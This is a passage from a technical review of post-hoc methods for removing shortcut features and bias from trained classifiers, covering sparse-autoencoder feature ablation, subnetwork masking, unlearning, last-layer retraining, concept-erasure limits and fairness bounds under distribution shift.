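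When the correction was applied to a digit model that had never learned the colour shortcut, the threshold still flagged one or two vectors on average, and worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set. An auditor who only suspects a shortcut could therefore make a sound model worse.

### Switching off sparse features

A sparse autoencoder splits activations into far more parts than the layer has dimensions, but uses only a few of them for any one input. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these autoencoders, give the basic form as

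$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The second term pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. Each entry is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female pronouns. Training the autoencoder requires no labels. Setting a feature's entry to zero before reconstructing the activations switches that feature off.

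In 2024, Marks and colleagues used this to build a correction method called SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming). It estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's output, and a person then inspects the most influential features and switches off those unrelated to the task. Marks and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that told professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training set every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier was right on only 63% of a balanced test set. Switching off 55 features raised its accuracy to 88.5%. Then refitting the classifier on the same biased data raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

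SAEBench replaces the human judge with a ranking. It trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut, finds the features that contribute most to it, and switches off a fixed number of them, usually 20. The spurious correlation removal score is then

$$S = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{q_{\text{ideal}} - q_{\text{before}}}$$

Each $q$ is an accuracy on balanced data: $q_{\text{before}}$ for the biased classifier, $q_{\text{after}}$ for the same classifier with the features switched off, and $q_{\text{ideal}}$ for a classifier that learned the intended task directly. Using SHIFT's accuracies from before refitting, the score would be $(88.5 - 63)/(93 - 63) = 0.85$.

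Karvonen and colleagues compute the score for four pairs of professions, where the shortcut is gender, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where it is the review's sentiment. For most designs, larger autoencoders scored worse, perhaps because they split one concept into many narrow features. A design that learns features at several levels of detail avoided this in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, but its advantage disappeared in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The balanced test texts came from the same dataset as the biased training texts, so the score measures robustness only to a subpopulation shift.

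The biographies may also be too easy a test. After deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training set, a linear classifier on an early layer of the same model reaches 93.7% on balanced data and 89.2% on its worst group. SHIFT without refitting reaches 76% on the worst group. Much of SHIFT's gain seems to come from individual words too. Switching off only the ten features directly after the word embeddings, where the model has done little more than look up each word, gives 85.6%. SHIFT could still work better on a shortcut that nobody has noticed or that doesn't depend on particular words, but the biographies can't establish that.

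In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off sparse autoencoder features in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. They chose features that were more active on average when the shortcut was present, so they needed shortcut labels. On CelebA, where they made sex the label and hair colour the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, it rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. When they allowed the other groups to lose up to four points, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. Switching off CLIP's own neurons, chosen in the same way, barely helped.

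Their other experiment tested a correction on data from elsewhere, which is rare. Writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues overlaid synthetic text on ordinary photographs, found 495 of 49,152 features that responded to it, and switched them off. This raised accuracy on three sets of such attacks made by other researchers, though by very different amounts (from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%). Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 points.

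### Do sparse features survive a change of input?

Switching off a feature removes a concept only if the feature responds wherever the concept occurs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, although they were training classifiers, not removing shortcuts. For each task, they fitted one logistic regression to the sparse features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and another to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. They then changed the inputs on eight tasks, for example by translating the text, altering the spelling of names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The classifiers that used sparse features often generalised worse than those that used raw activations.

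One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French.

They also checked whether the classifiers had relied on irrelevant features. On three of the tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than it had fallen when the inputs changed. The larger problem was that relevant features were too narrow. If a "gender" feature is equally narrow, switching it off could correct a classifier on English biographies but leave the bias intact on French ones.

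Sparse features can still help people notice a shortcut. One feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it turned out to respond mostly to punctuation. It worked because the machine-written texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often. However, Kantamneni and colleagues reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary logistic regression over a large body of text and looking at where it was most active.

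### Switching off neurons

Another option is to search for a smaller network inside the original that relies less on the shortcut. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call their method bias-invariant subnetwork extraction (BISE). It gives each neuron, or each filter in an image network, a trainable number $m_i$ and lets its output $h_i$ through only if that number is not negative:

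$$\hat{h}_i = h_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{m_i \geq 0\}$$

Gradient descent adjusts the $m_i$ while all the original weights stay fixed. (A step function has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes an approximate one.) The objective has two parts:

$$J = \mathcal{L}_r + \gamma\, \mathcal{I}(\hat{b}, b)$$

$\mathcal{L}_r$ is the usual classification loss with more weight on rare groups. With two classes and 95% bias-aligned examples, each bias-conflicting example counts 19 times as much as an aligned one. The second part estimates how much an auxiliary classifier can still learn about the shortcut $b$ from the remaining activations.

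Nearly all of BISE's accuracy gain comes from the weighting. On digits whose background colour matched the label in 99% of training images, the original network scored 88.9% on an unbiased test set. BISE raised this to 96.1% with both parts, 96.0% with the weighting alone, and 91.1% with the second part alone. The second part mainly led BISE to switch off more of the network.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested BISE on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the shortcut is any mention of a demographic identity. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4%, matching group DRO. That result came from the mask that performed best on a validation set during the search. The final mask reached only 67.9%, so 12.5 points of the 20.8-point gain came from choosing when to stop. That choice may not suit a population unlike the validation set.

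The method also depends on a suitable subnetwork being there to find. In Corrupted-CIFAR10, the task is to recognise ten kinds of object, and the shortcut is a type of image distortion. Accuracy on the unbiased test set was:

| Share bias-aligned in training | Original | BISE | BISE, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
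| 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |

When at least 99% of the training images followed the shortcut, switching neurons off did not help on average, but changing the remaining weights did. This suggests that the original network had not learned enough about the objects themselves.

BISE itself avoids retraining only in the sense that it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning the subnetwork, as in the last column of the table, is retraining. With the published settings, BISE's search makes about 100 passes over the original training set. It also needs a shortcut label for every training example, so an auditor with a frozen model and a few hundred images couldn't run it. De Moura Matos and colleagues offer a version that guesses the shortcut labels from the predictions of a model trained for a single pass, since networks tend to learn shortcuts early. On CelebA, this version raised accuracy on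 the unbiased test set from 76.5% to 87.5%, averaged over the three best runs.

### Unlearning the biased examples

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* compares several unlearning methods. Each splits the training data into a "forget" set, which contains the examples blamed for the bias, and a "retain" set. Gradient ascent then changes the weights $\theta$ to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set:

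$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \right)$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has the same goal but freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them, so an operator can later remove the correction. The teacher-student method trains the model to imitate a teacher on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. The teacher here is a model trained from scratch on the retain set, so this method requires retraining first.

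The most striking result is a 97% reduction in the demographic parity gap on CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling and the protected attribute was sex. The accuracy column puts it in perspective:

| Method | Test accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.20% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 50.90% | 97% smaller | 98% smaller |
| LoRA | 88.25% | 12% larger | 19% smaller |
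| Teacher-student | 91.01% | 58% smaller | 71% larger |
| Retraining on the retain set | 92.33% | 30% larger | 2% smaller |

After gradient ascent, the model answered a yes-or-no question about as accurately as random guessing. Small gaps between groups are little evidence of fairness here, since a model that gave everyone the same answer would have no gap. Gradient ascent still received the best overall score because the scoring formula gives forgetting, privacy and speed four times the weight of accuracy or fairness.

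Even the model in the last row, which was trained without the forget set, had a larger parity gap than the original. Removing the influence of those examples is therefore evidently not the same as removing the shortcut.

The difference is clearer in the other experiments. In one, the researchers added a red square to half of the training photographs of birds. These photographs, which were correctly labelled, formed the forget set. The evaluation counts low accuracy on them as success, and LoRA reduced that accuracy from 99.8% to 48.7%. But after a good correction, the model would still recognise these birds, using the features of the bird rather than the square.

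Another method for correcting the same model used copies of the images with the square covered up, but the gaps grew by 35%. According to the paper, this happened because the correction only removed squares, so the absence of a square became a new clue to the class. The method would also need copies of images from other classes with a square added.

LoRA worked best against the red square, reducing the gaps by 30%, but on CelebA it widened one gap while narrowing the other. The choice of unlearning method therefore depends on the bias, even though all the test images came from the same three datasets as the training images.

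### Fine-tuning most of the weights a little

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, a method for medical image classifiers, try to avoid this kind of damage by changing each weight according to what it does. They estimate how much each weight matters for the diagnosis and how much it matters for a measure of bias based on equalised odds. For a model that gives image $x$ the probability $f(x)$ of disease, the measure is

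$$\mathcal{B} = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Big|\, \overline{\log f(x)}_{A=0,\,Y=y} - \overline{\log f(x)}_{A=1,\,Y=y} \Big|$$

where each bar denotes an average over patients with that demographic attribute $A$ and true diagnosis $Y$. The comparison of the two estimates gives a "soft mask", which lets weights that matter mostly for bias change a lot and weights that matter mostly for diagnosis change a little. Fine-tuning then proceeds in two steps. It first updates the feature extractor through the mask, and then resets part of the final layer and trains that layer again.

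This takes a few passes over a small dataset, at most a quarter the size of the original training set, with labels for both the diagnosis and the demographic attribute. Yan and colleagues balance the dataset so that the demographic groups are the same size and have the same proportions of each diagnosis. The method doesn't require the original training data, a practical advantage over BISE. But nearly every weight can change, so it is a short round of retraining rather than a strictly post-hoc correction.

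It has also had a harder test than the methods that change less. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned on data from the validation set, then tested on skin photographs and chest X-rays from other datasets. They report that it was fairer and diagnosed more accurately on those images than nine competing methods.

### Refitting only the last layer

Retraining only the final layer is a much smaller change, and it works very well on the standard benchmarks. The best-known version is deep feature reweighting. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, who presented it in 2023, claimed that last-layer retraining is "sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations". They argued that standard training does learn the core features, but that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. They fit the new layer to held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

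Vitry and colleagues quote worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for fitting a new linear layer, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO, which retrains the whole network. Fitting only the new layer thus does about as well, and it needs group labels only for the held-out data.

LaBonte and colleagues later reported (2023) that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out data were a random part of the training set, in which the same groups were rare. They called this a "free lunch". *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this result.

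Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, neural collapse, in which long training pulls the activations of all images in a class towards the class average. The largest groups dominate that average, so collapse would bias the original last layer towards them. Held-out images don't collapse in this way, so a classifier fitted to them might find a fairer boundary with the widest possible margin. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training, and the refitted classifier approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly.

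Group balance was the better explanation. The refit did no better than standard training when the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out data were better balanced. Hill and colleagues also compared refits with whole networks trained on data of the same size and balance. The correlation between the two worst-group accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The balance of the data seems to matter more than which layers are trained on it.

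This also accounts for refits that appear to need no group labels. Some balance only the classes. Blond men are about 0.9% of CelebA's training images but about 6% of its blond people, so giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises the blond men's share to roughly 3%. Automatic feature reweighting goes further and gives each held-out example $i$ a weight

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, \hat{p}_i)$$

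where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in that class. With $\gamma = 4$, an example to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one in the same class to which it gave 0.95. Since the original model does badly on rare groups, this weights them up without anyone having to name them.

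### Earlier layers and other shifts

A new classifier can also be fitted to an earlier layer's activations, which may work better than the last layer's. In a small example using the professor-and-nurse biographies, gendered words were deleted from the biased training set. A linear classifier on layer 1 of the language model then scored 93.7% on balanced data, but one on layer 4 scored only 86.5%. First names and other hints of gender remained in the text and may have influenced the layer 4 classifier more. In another model, a classifier placed directly after the word embeddings reached 92.7%.

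This is one easy task, in which single words reveal the profession. For a task that requires more processing, an early layer might not yet contain the core feature. The CLIP experiments also suggest that the right depth depends on the shortcut. With the stricter rule for choosing features, Joseph and colleagues got their best Waterbirds result at layer 2 and their best CelebA results at layers 7 and 8. They suggest that later layers mix backgrounds, which cover the whole image, with other features, but make a localised feature such as blond hair easier to isolate.

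There is much less evidence on whether a refit made for one shift helps with another. In Hill and colleagues' four benchmarks, the new data differ from the training data at most in group proportions, which the refit balances. If one camera took all the held-out pictures, balancing the backgrounds does not train the new classifier to ignore that camera's peculiarities. Yan and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since they balanced their data only by diagnosis and demographic attribute and still reported gains on images from other sources. But they changed most of the network, and training only a new last layer might not produce the same gains.

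## When should a correction survive a shift, in theory?

Every correction is estimated from the distribution it was fitted on, and its formula stays the same when the inputs change. A network with two activations is enough to show which changes the correction still works under.

Let the label $y$ and the attribute $a$ each be +1 or −1. (The letter $a$ now stands for the attribute, not the activations.) The activations are

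$$x = (y + \varepsilon,\; a)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The first coordinate is the core feature and the second is the shortcut. If $a$ agrees with $y$ in 95% of the training data, the best classifier uses both coordinates. It is right on 99% of bias-aligned examples and 32% of bias-conflicting ones.

The correction removes the second coordinate and predicts the sign of the first. The prediction is correct unless the noise gives $y + \varepsilon$ the opposite sign from $y$, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the prediction no longer depends on the attribute, accuracy is the same in all four groups, and overall accuracy does not change with the group proportions.

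Now suppose a new camera adds $0.5a$ to the first coordinate:

$$x = (y + 0.5a + \varepsilon,\; a)$$

For examples with $y = +1$, accuracy becomes $\Phi(1.5) = 93.3\%$ when $a = +1$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 69.1\%$ when $a = -1$. This 24-point gap appears because the attribute now affects the first coordinate, and the old projection deletes only the second.

Re-estimating the direction after the shift would restore accuracy to 84.1%. The difference of means within one class is now $(1, 2)$, and projecting out that direction leaves a multiple of $x_1 - 0.5x_2 = y + \varepsilon$. But this requires labelled images from the new camera and access to both coordinates. If the old projection has already deleted $x_2$, no later step can subtract $0.5x_2$ from $x_1$.

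The old correction still helps on the new camera's images, where the corrected classifier is right on 69% of bias-conflicting examples and the original on only 17%. But the corrected classifier is no longer equally accurate across groups. Nobody would notice this from its average accuracy, which rises from 84.1% to 92.1% if 95% of the new examples are bias-aligned.

The example also assumes that the first estimate was exact. For LEACE, the erasure method that equalises group averages, He and colleagues show that sampling error leaves some of the attribute in new data even without a shift. After the activations are rescaled to equal variance, the remaining squared difference between the group averages is roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of activations and $n$ is the number of fitting examples. A layer twice as wide therefore needs about twice as many examples for the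 same precision.

### What has to stay the same

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a model's error and fairness gaps carry over from the fitting data to deployment. Let $S$ be the environment (fitting data or deployment), $V$ the classifier's input, $Y$ the label and $A$ the attribute. Then $V \perp S \mid A$ means that $V$ has the same distribution in both environments among people with the same $A$.

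| What stays the same | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for a given input | $Y \perp S \mid V$ | The same input is equally likely to have each label in both environments |
| Demographic parity gap | $V \perp S \mid A$ | Within each demographic, the inputs have the same distribution |
| Equalised-odds gap | $V \perp S \mid Y, A$ | Within each demographic, people with the same label have the same distribution of inputs |

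After an activation edit, $V$ is the edited representation, so the conditions only have to hold for what remains after the edit. If the new camera had doubled the second coordinate and left the first unchanged, the original activations would have changed but the edited ones would not have. Removing an unstable feature therefore makes the conditions easier to meet.

If only the group proportions change, $y + \varepsilon$ keeps the same distribution within each group, so the third condition holds and the equalised-odds gap stays at zero. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves the same for any classifier that applies a threshold to a score, provided that only the label rates within each demographic change, as they did when the lender moved to a new town.

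The second condition fails, so the demographic parity gap can grow, as it did for the lender. If the attribute and label are unrelated at first but later agree 95% of the time, the corrected classifier's gap grows from zero to 61 percentage points.

The first condition concerns the error for a given input, so the average error can rise while the condition still holds, for example if values of the first coordinate near zero become more common. The condition can also fail while accuracy stays at 84.1%. This happens if the label +1 becomes more common, because each value of the first coordinate is then more likely to come with that label.

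All three fail with the new camera. With equal-sized groups, the probability that $y = +1$ given an edited activation of 1 falls from 88% to 83%, and both fairness gaps grow from zero to 24 points. The probability of each label for a given activation has changed, even though the correct label for each photograph is the same.

Real shifts often involve several changes at once. A new medical device may produce different images and also reach patients of different ages with different diseases. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift and found compound shifts in both medical applications they studied. A model could in principle use only features that satisfy the conditions, but they point out that a compound shift may leave no such features.

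### How large can the gap become?

When the conditions fail, it may still be possible to bound how unfair a model becomes. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive upper bounds on the fairness gap of a fixed model, provided the user can specify a limit on how far each demographic's data will shift.

In the simplest case, the share of people whose true label is positive changes by at most $B_g$ in demographic $g$, while the inputs for each label stay the same. For two demographics, the demographic parity gap then satisfies

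$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} \leq \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + \sum_g B_g\, |\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g|$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The lender's model had rates of 90% and 10%, and the share of applicants who would repay fell by 20 points in one demographic only. The bound is $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 16 points, which is exactly the gap that appeared.

If the share had fallen by 20 points in both demographics, the bound would have been 32 points, but the true gap would have been zero. Chen and colleagues note this weakness, which arises because the limits $B_g$ give the size of each change but not its direction. The bound is therefore tight when the shares move in opposite directions and loose when they move in the same direction. The bound also grows with the model's accuracy. A model that approves people at random has equal true and false positive rates, so this kind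 of shift can't create a gap.

For covariate shift, they compare how common each input is in the new data and in the old. Let $\omega_g(x)$ be that ratio within demographic $g$, and let $p_g$ be the share of the demographic that the model approves on the old data. Then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} \leq \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + \sum_g \sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)\,\text{Var}(\omega_g)}$$

Suppose half of the inputs become 1.5 times as common and the other half become half as common, so the variance is 0.25. If the model approves half of each demographic, each approval rate can move by 25 points, and the gap can grow by 50. It grows that much only if the more common inputs are exactly the ones the model approves in one demographic and rejects in the other. The bound also requires the old data to cover every kind of input in the new data. If a new camera produces images the old one could not, the ratio is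 not finite and the bound doesn't apply.

To bound the equal opportunity gap under covariate shift, the user needs a range for each demographic's true positive rate, and the main difficulty is finding those ranges. If the rate will be between 80% and 90% for women and between 75% and 88% for men, the gap can't exceed 15 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1.6 million US census records. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. When the classifiers were moved from 2014 data to 2018 data, the bound on demographic parity was above the true change but of the same order of magnitude. When they were moved between states, the bound was useful only for some decision thresholds. The bounds don't cover compound shifts unless the user knows something about the intermediate distributions.

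In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) study the case where the inputs change but the group proportions don't. They compute the worst fairness gap over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another, and one version of it limits how far any single example can move. If the limit is 0.5 along the first coordinate, the worst case for the corrected two-coordinate classifier is exactly the shift caused by the new camera, with its gap of 24 points.

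This certificate suits a change of camera better than a ratio of probabilities does, because it allows for inputs that never occurred before. But someone has to choose the distance before seeing the new images. Ehyaei and colleagues also assume that the labels and attributes are correct and that inputs don't cluster too densely at the decision boundary.

### Why complete erasure can destroy the core feature

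If the attribute correlates with the core feature, erasing every trace of the attribute to guard against such surprises can require erasing the core feature too.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) show this with two verbs in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. In their example, a language model represents each verb with two coordinates, one for the lemma ("go" or "walk") and one for its number (singular or plural). In their imaginary text, 70% of the verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk". Setting the number coordinate to zero is the right edit, since it leaves the lemma alone. But the lemma still reveals the number, because "go" is always singular in this text and "walk" always plural. The lemma coordinate therefore contains 0.88 bits of information about number, as much as there was before the edit. Reducing this to zero would require making the two lemmas indistinguishable.

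(They adapted the case from *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), which shows that even under favourable conditions, a classifier trained to detect a concept also gives weight to other features.)

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general limit. If an edited representation $Z$ contains no information about the attribute $A$, the information it keeps about the original representation $X$ satisfies

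$$I(Z; X) \leq H(X \mid A)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. It is zero for the two verbs. In a simplified Waterbirds, each image consists only of a bird and a background, the two birds are equally common, and 95% are on their usual background. The right-hand side is then 0.29 bits, less than the 1 bit needed to record which bird is in the picture. Without the correlation between bird and background, the limit would be 1 bit and the edit could keep the bird. The loss therefore comes from the correlation in the population, even if the network represents bird and background perfectly separately.

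Guerner and colleagues therefore change the criterion by measuring the remaining information in an artificial population where the two coordinates are independent, so that "go" and "walks" also occur. In that population, the lemma carries no information about number, and the right edit meets the criterion. In this report's terms, they evaluate the edit after a subpopulation shift that breaks the correlation.

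An edit that passes on the fitting data can fail after the same shift. In the earlier bird example, when 95% of the birds were on their usual background, removing the mixed direction $s + 0.9t$ put the average image at about 0.04 for both backgrounds. On a balanced test set, the same edit gives an average of −0.30 for water and 0.37 for land, so a linear classifier can detect the background again. Task-conditional LEACE avoids this because it makes the averages for the two backgrounds equal within each class, and they stay equal when the group proportions change, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

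He and colleagues proved that when an attribute is correlated with the class, no edit can make the attribute groups' average activations equal both overall and within each class unless it also removes the class signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that many edits stop linear classifiers from predicting an attribute. One of them, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label, but He and colleagues show that it must then leave traces of the attribute within at least one class. Removing nonlinear traces doesn't resolve the conflict either, because a useful representation that is fully independent of the attribute over the whole population must still reveal it within classes. However, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that nonlinear erasure does less damage to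 the representations of more capable models, which separate concepts better.

Removal therefore makes sense only if we expect deployment to differ from training. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for representations that are independent of a protected attribute. If the attribute's features helped predict the label in training, removing them must lose useful information on test data from the same distribution. If they didn't help, an ideally trained model would not have encoded them, so there would be nothing to remove.

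A correction can help only under a distribution shift, and even then it may not. Jones and colleagues trained models on deliberately biased medical images and tested them on data without the added bias. Their method, which removes the group attribute during training, helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias changed how the disease looked in that group's images and the attribute was easy to detect. When the attribute was hard to detect, removing it lowered accuracy for both groups.

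### Are fairness and robustness the same problem?

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove a limited version of the claim that a fair model is also robust. If the claim held in general, a fairness correction would need no separate test under shift. Their example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. They assume that disease and sex both affect the image, neither causes the other, and the image contains enough information to recover the features the disease produced.

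Suppose that among patients with the same diagnosis, the model's scores have the same distribution for both sexes, which is a stronger form of equalised odds. The model's average loss then stays the same however the correlation between sex and disease changes, as long as the overall prevalence of the disease stays the same. This is because the average loss is a weighted average of the losses in the four groups defined by sex and diagnosis. Women and men with the same diagnosis have the same average loss, so moving weight between them doesn't change the overall average.

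The best model with this stability satisfies the stronger form of equalised odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever sex and disease correlate. It is also somewhat less accurate on the training population, where sex helps to predict the disease. The assumptions would fail for electrocardiograms if the attribute were age, because heart conditions look different in children and adults. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) likewise finds that the causal structure determines which group metric matches counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's prediction be the same if their protected attribute were different.

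Makar and D'Amour's result covers only changes in group proportions. The corrected two-coordinate classifier satisfies their fairness condition on the old camera's images, but a gap still appears on the new camera's images.

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, claims much more: that shortcuts, group imbalance and unfairness can be quantitatively equivalent, so that methods for one problem transfer to another. The paper measures bias as

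$$\mathcal{B} = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y)$$

the information that the model's predictions give about the attribute once the label is known. Its main theorem compares two problems with the same feature space and an overlap $\eta$ between their input distributions. If their biases differ by at most $\epsilon$, it states, their worst-group accuracies differ by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}/\eta$.

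The two-coordinate example contradicts this. The corrected classifier has $\mathcal{B} = 0$ because the attribute doesn't affect its predictions. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, $\mathcal{B}$ is still zero, but accuracy falls from 84.1% to 69.1% in every group, a 15-point difference where the theorem allows none. The overlap is about 0.68, well above the 0.2 that Mehta gives as a typical minimum. The proof goes wrong where it bounds the distance between the two loss distributions. It derives a bound that depends on the overlap and doesn't shrink with $\epsilon$, but the next line replaces that bound with one that shrinks with $\epsilon$.

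When both labels are equally common, a corollary equates a correlation of strength $\alpha$ with an imbalance of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ to one. If 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the ratio is 19 to 1. This is also the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds on water, 95 to 5, so the imbalance is the same correlation expressed as a ratio, not a second problem with the same effect.

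The experiments also fail to support the claim. Mehta reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, differs by 3.7 points, but the paper's results for standard training are 47.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 24 points. Mehta also reports that last-layer retraining fitted on CelebA reached 78.9% on Adult Income, close to the 80.4% from fitting it there directly. But CelebA consists of photographs, and Adult Income is a table of facts such as age and occupation. The theorem requires a shared feature space, which these datasets don't have, and Mehta doesn't explain how a last layer fitted on one could work on the other.

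## How is robustness to shift measured?

Whether a correction still works after a shift depends on whole distributions, which nobody can observe in full. So researchers change something about the data and compare scores, and what they can conclude depends on what they changed.

### What to change

The easiest thing to vary is how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. When Holstege and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set was:

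| Share bias-aligned in fitting data | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.3% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 81.7% | 72.4% |
| LEACE | 87.6% | 86.2% | 81.0% | 73.7% | 61.1% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.8% |

LEACE does no harm at 60% and costs 11 points at 90%, so a test at a single strength could have supported either verdict.

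However, a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the shortcut. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) makes this point about its own test tasks, which it builds from everyday photographs by varying how often two things appear together. If the model ignores the shortcut, a correction can only do damage. As a control, Holstege and colleagues trained BERT to recognise contradictions using only sentence pairs that lacked the shortcut, which was two exclamation marks at the end. They then fitted each removal method on data that did contain the shortcut and applied it to this clean model. Joint subspace estimation did not reduce accuracy, while the other methods reduced it more as the correlation grew stronger.

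Adding or removing a shortcut in otherwise identical inputs directly measures how much a model relies on it. If adding a watermark changes the prediction, the watermark caused the change. Delzer and Bender applied this method to artificial images defined by two brightness values, generating an image for every combination and plotting where the model's prediction switched. The method works only for shortcuts that can be edited without changing anything else, which is much easier for a watermark than for a person's sex.

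Testing on an independently collected dataset comes closest to deployment, but it changes the equipment, the population and the labelling all at once. Comparing hospitals can show whether models that are fair at one tend to be fair at another, but not which difference between the hospitals matters. Researchers can instead change only the context or format, for example by translating a text or rewording a prompt, which keeps the right answer fixed and still lets them compare matched inputs. But they choose those changes, and users may introduce others.

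Researchers can also test a corrected model on a shortcut that the correction didn't target. Such shortcuts sometimes arise by accident. In one of Delzer and Bender's small samples of tissue images, a black bar appeared only on healthy tissue. In another sample, the background colour of portraits seemed to correlate with hair colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either feature, so they couldn't measure how these shortcuts affected the corrected models.

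### Scores before and after

Judging whether a gain lasts takes at least four measurements of each score: the original and the corrected model, each on the old data and on the new. The retained gain summarises them as a ratio. If $m$ is a score on the fitting distribution and $m'$ is the same score after the shift, then

$$R = \frac{m'_{\text{corrected}} - m'_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{corrected}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

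For a fairness gap, the gain is the reduction in the gap. The made-up example of a new camera, with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, gives three different answers:

| Score | Old camera: original → corrected | New camera: original → corrected | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 72.5% → 85% | 72.5% → 70% | −0.20 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% → 80% | 50% → 55% | 0.17 |
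| Gap between the groups | 45 → 10 points | 45 → 30 points | 0.43 |

The fairness gap looks best because it can shrink when accuracy falls on the group that was doing well. With the new camera, the correction narrows the gap by 15 points, but 10 of those come from lower accuracy on that group. In the experiments reported in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, the only two earlier methods that substantially shrank the gaps also lowered accuracy on balanced data, except at the strongest positive correlations. Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the fairness gap therefore belong together in any report of a correction.

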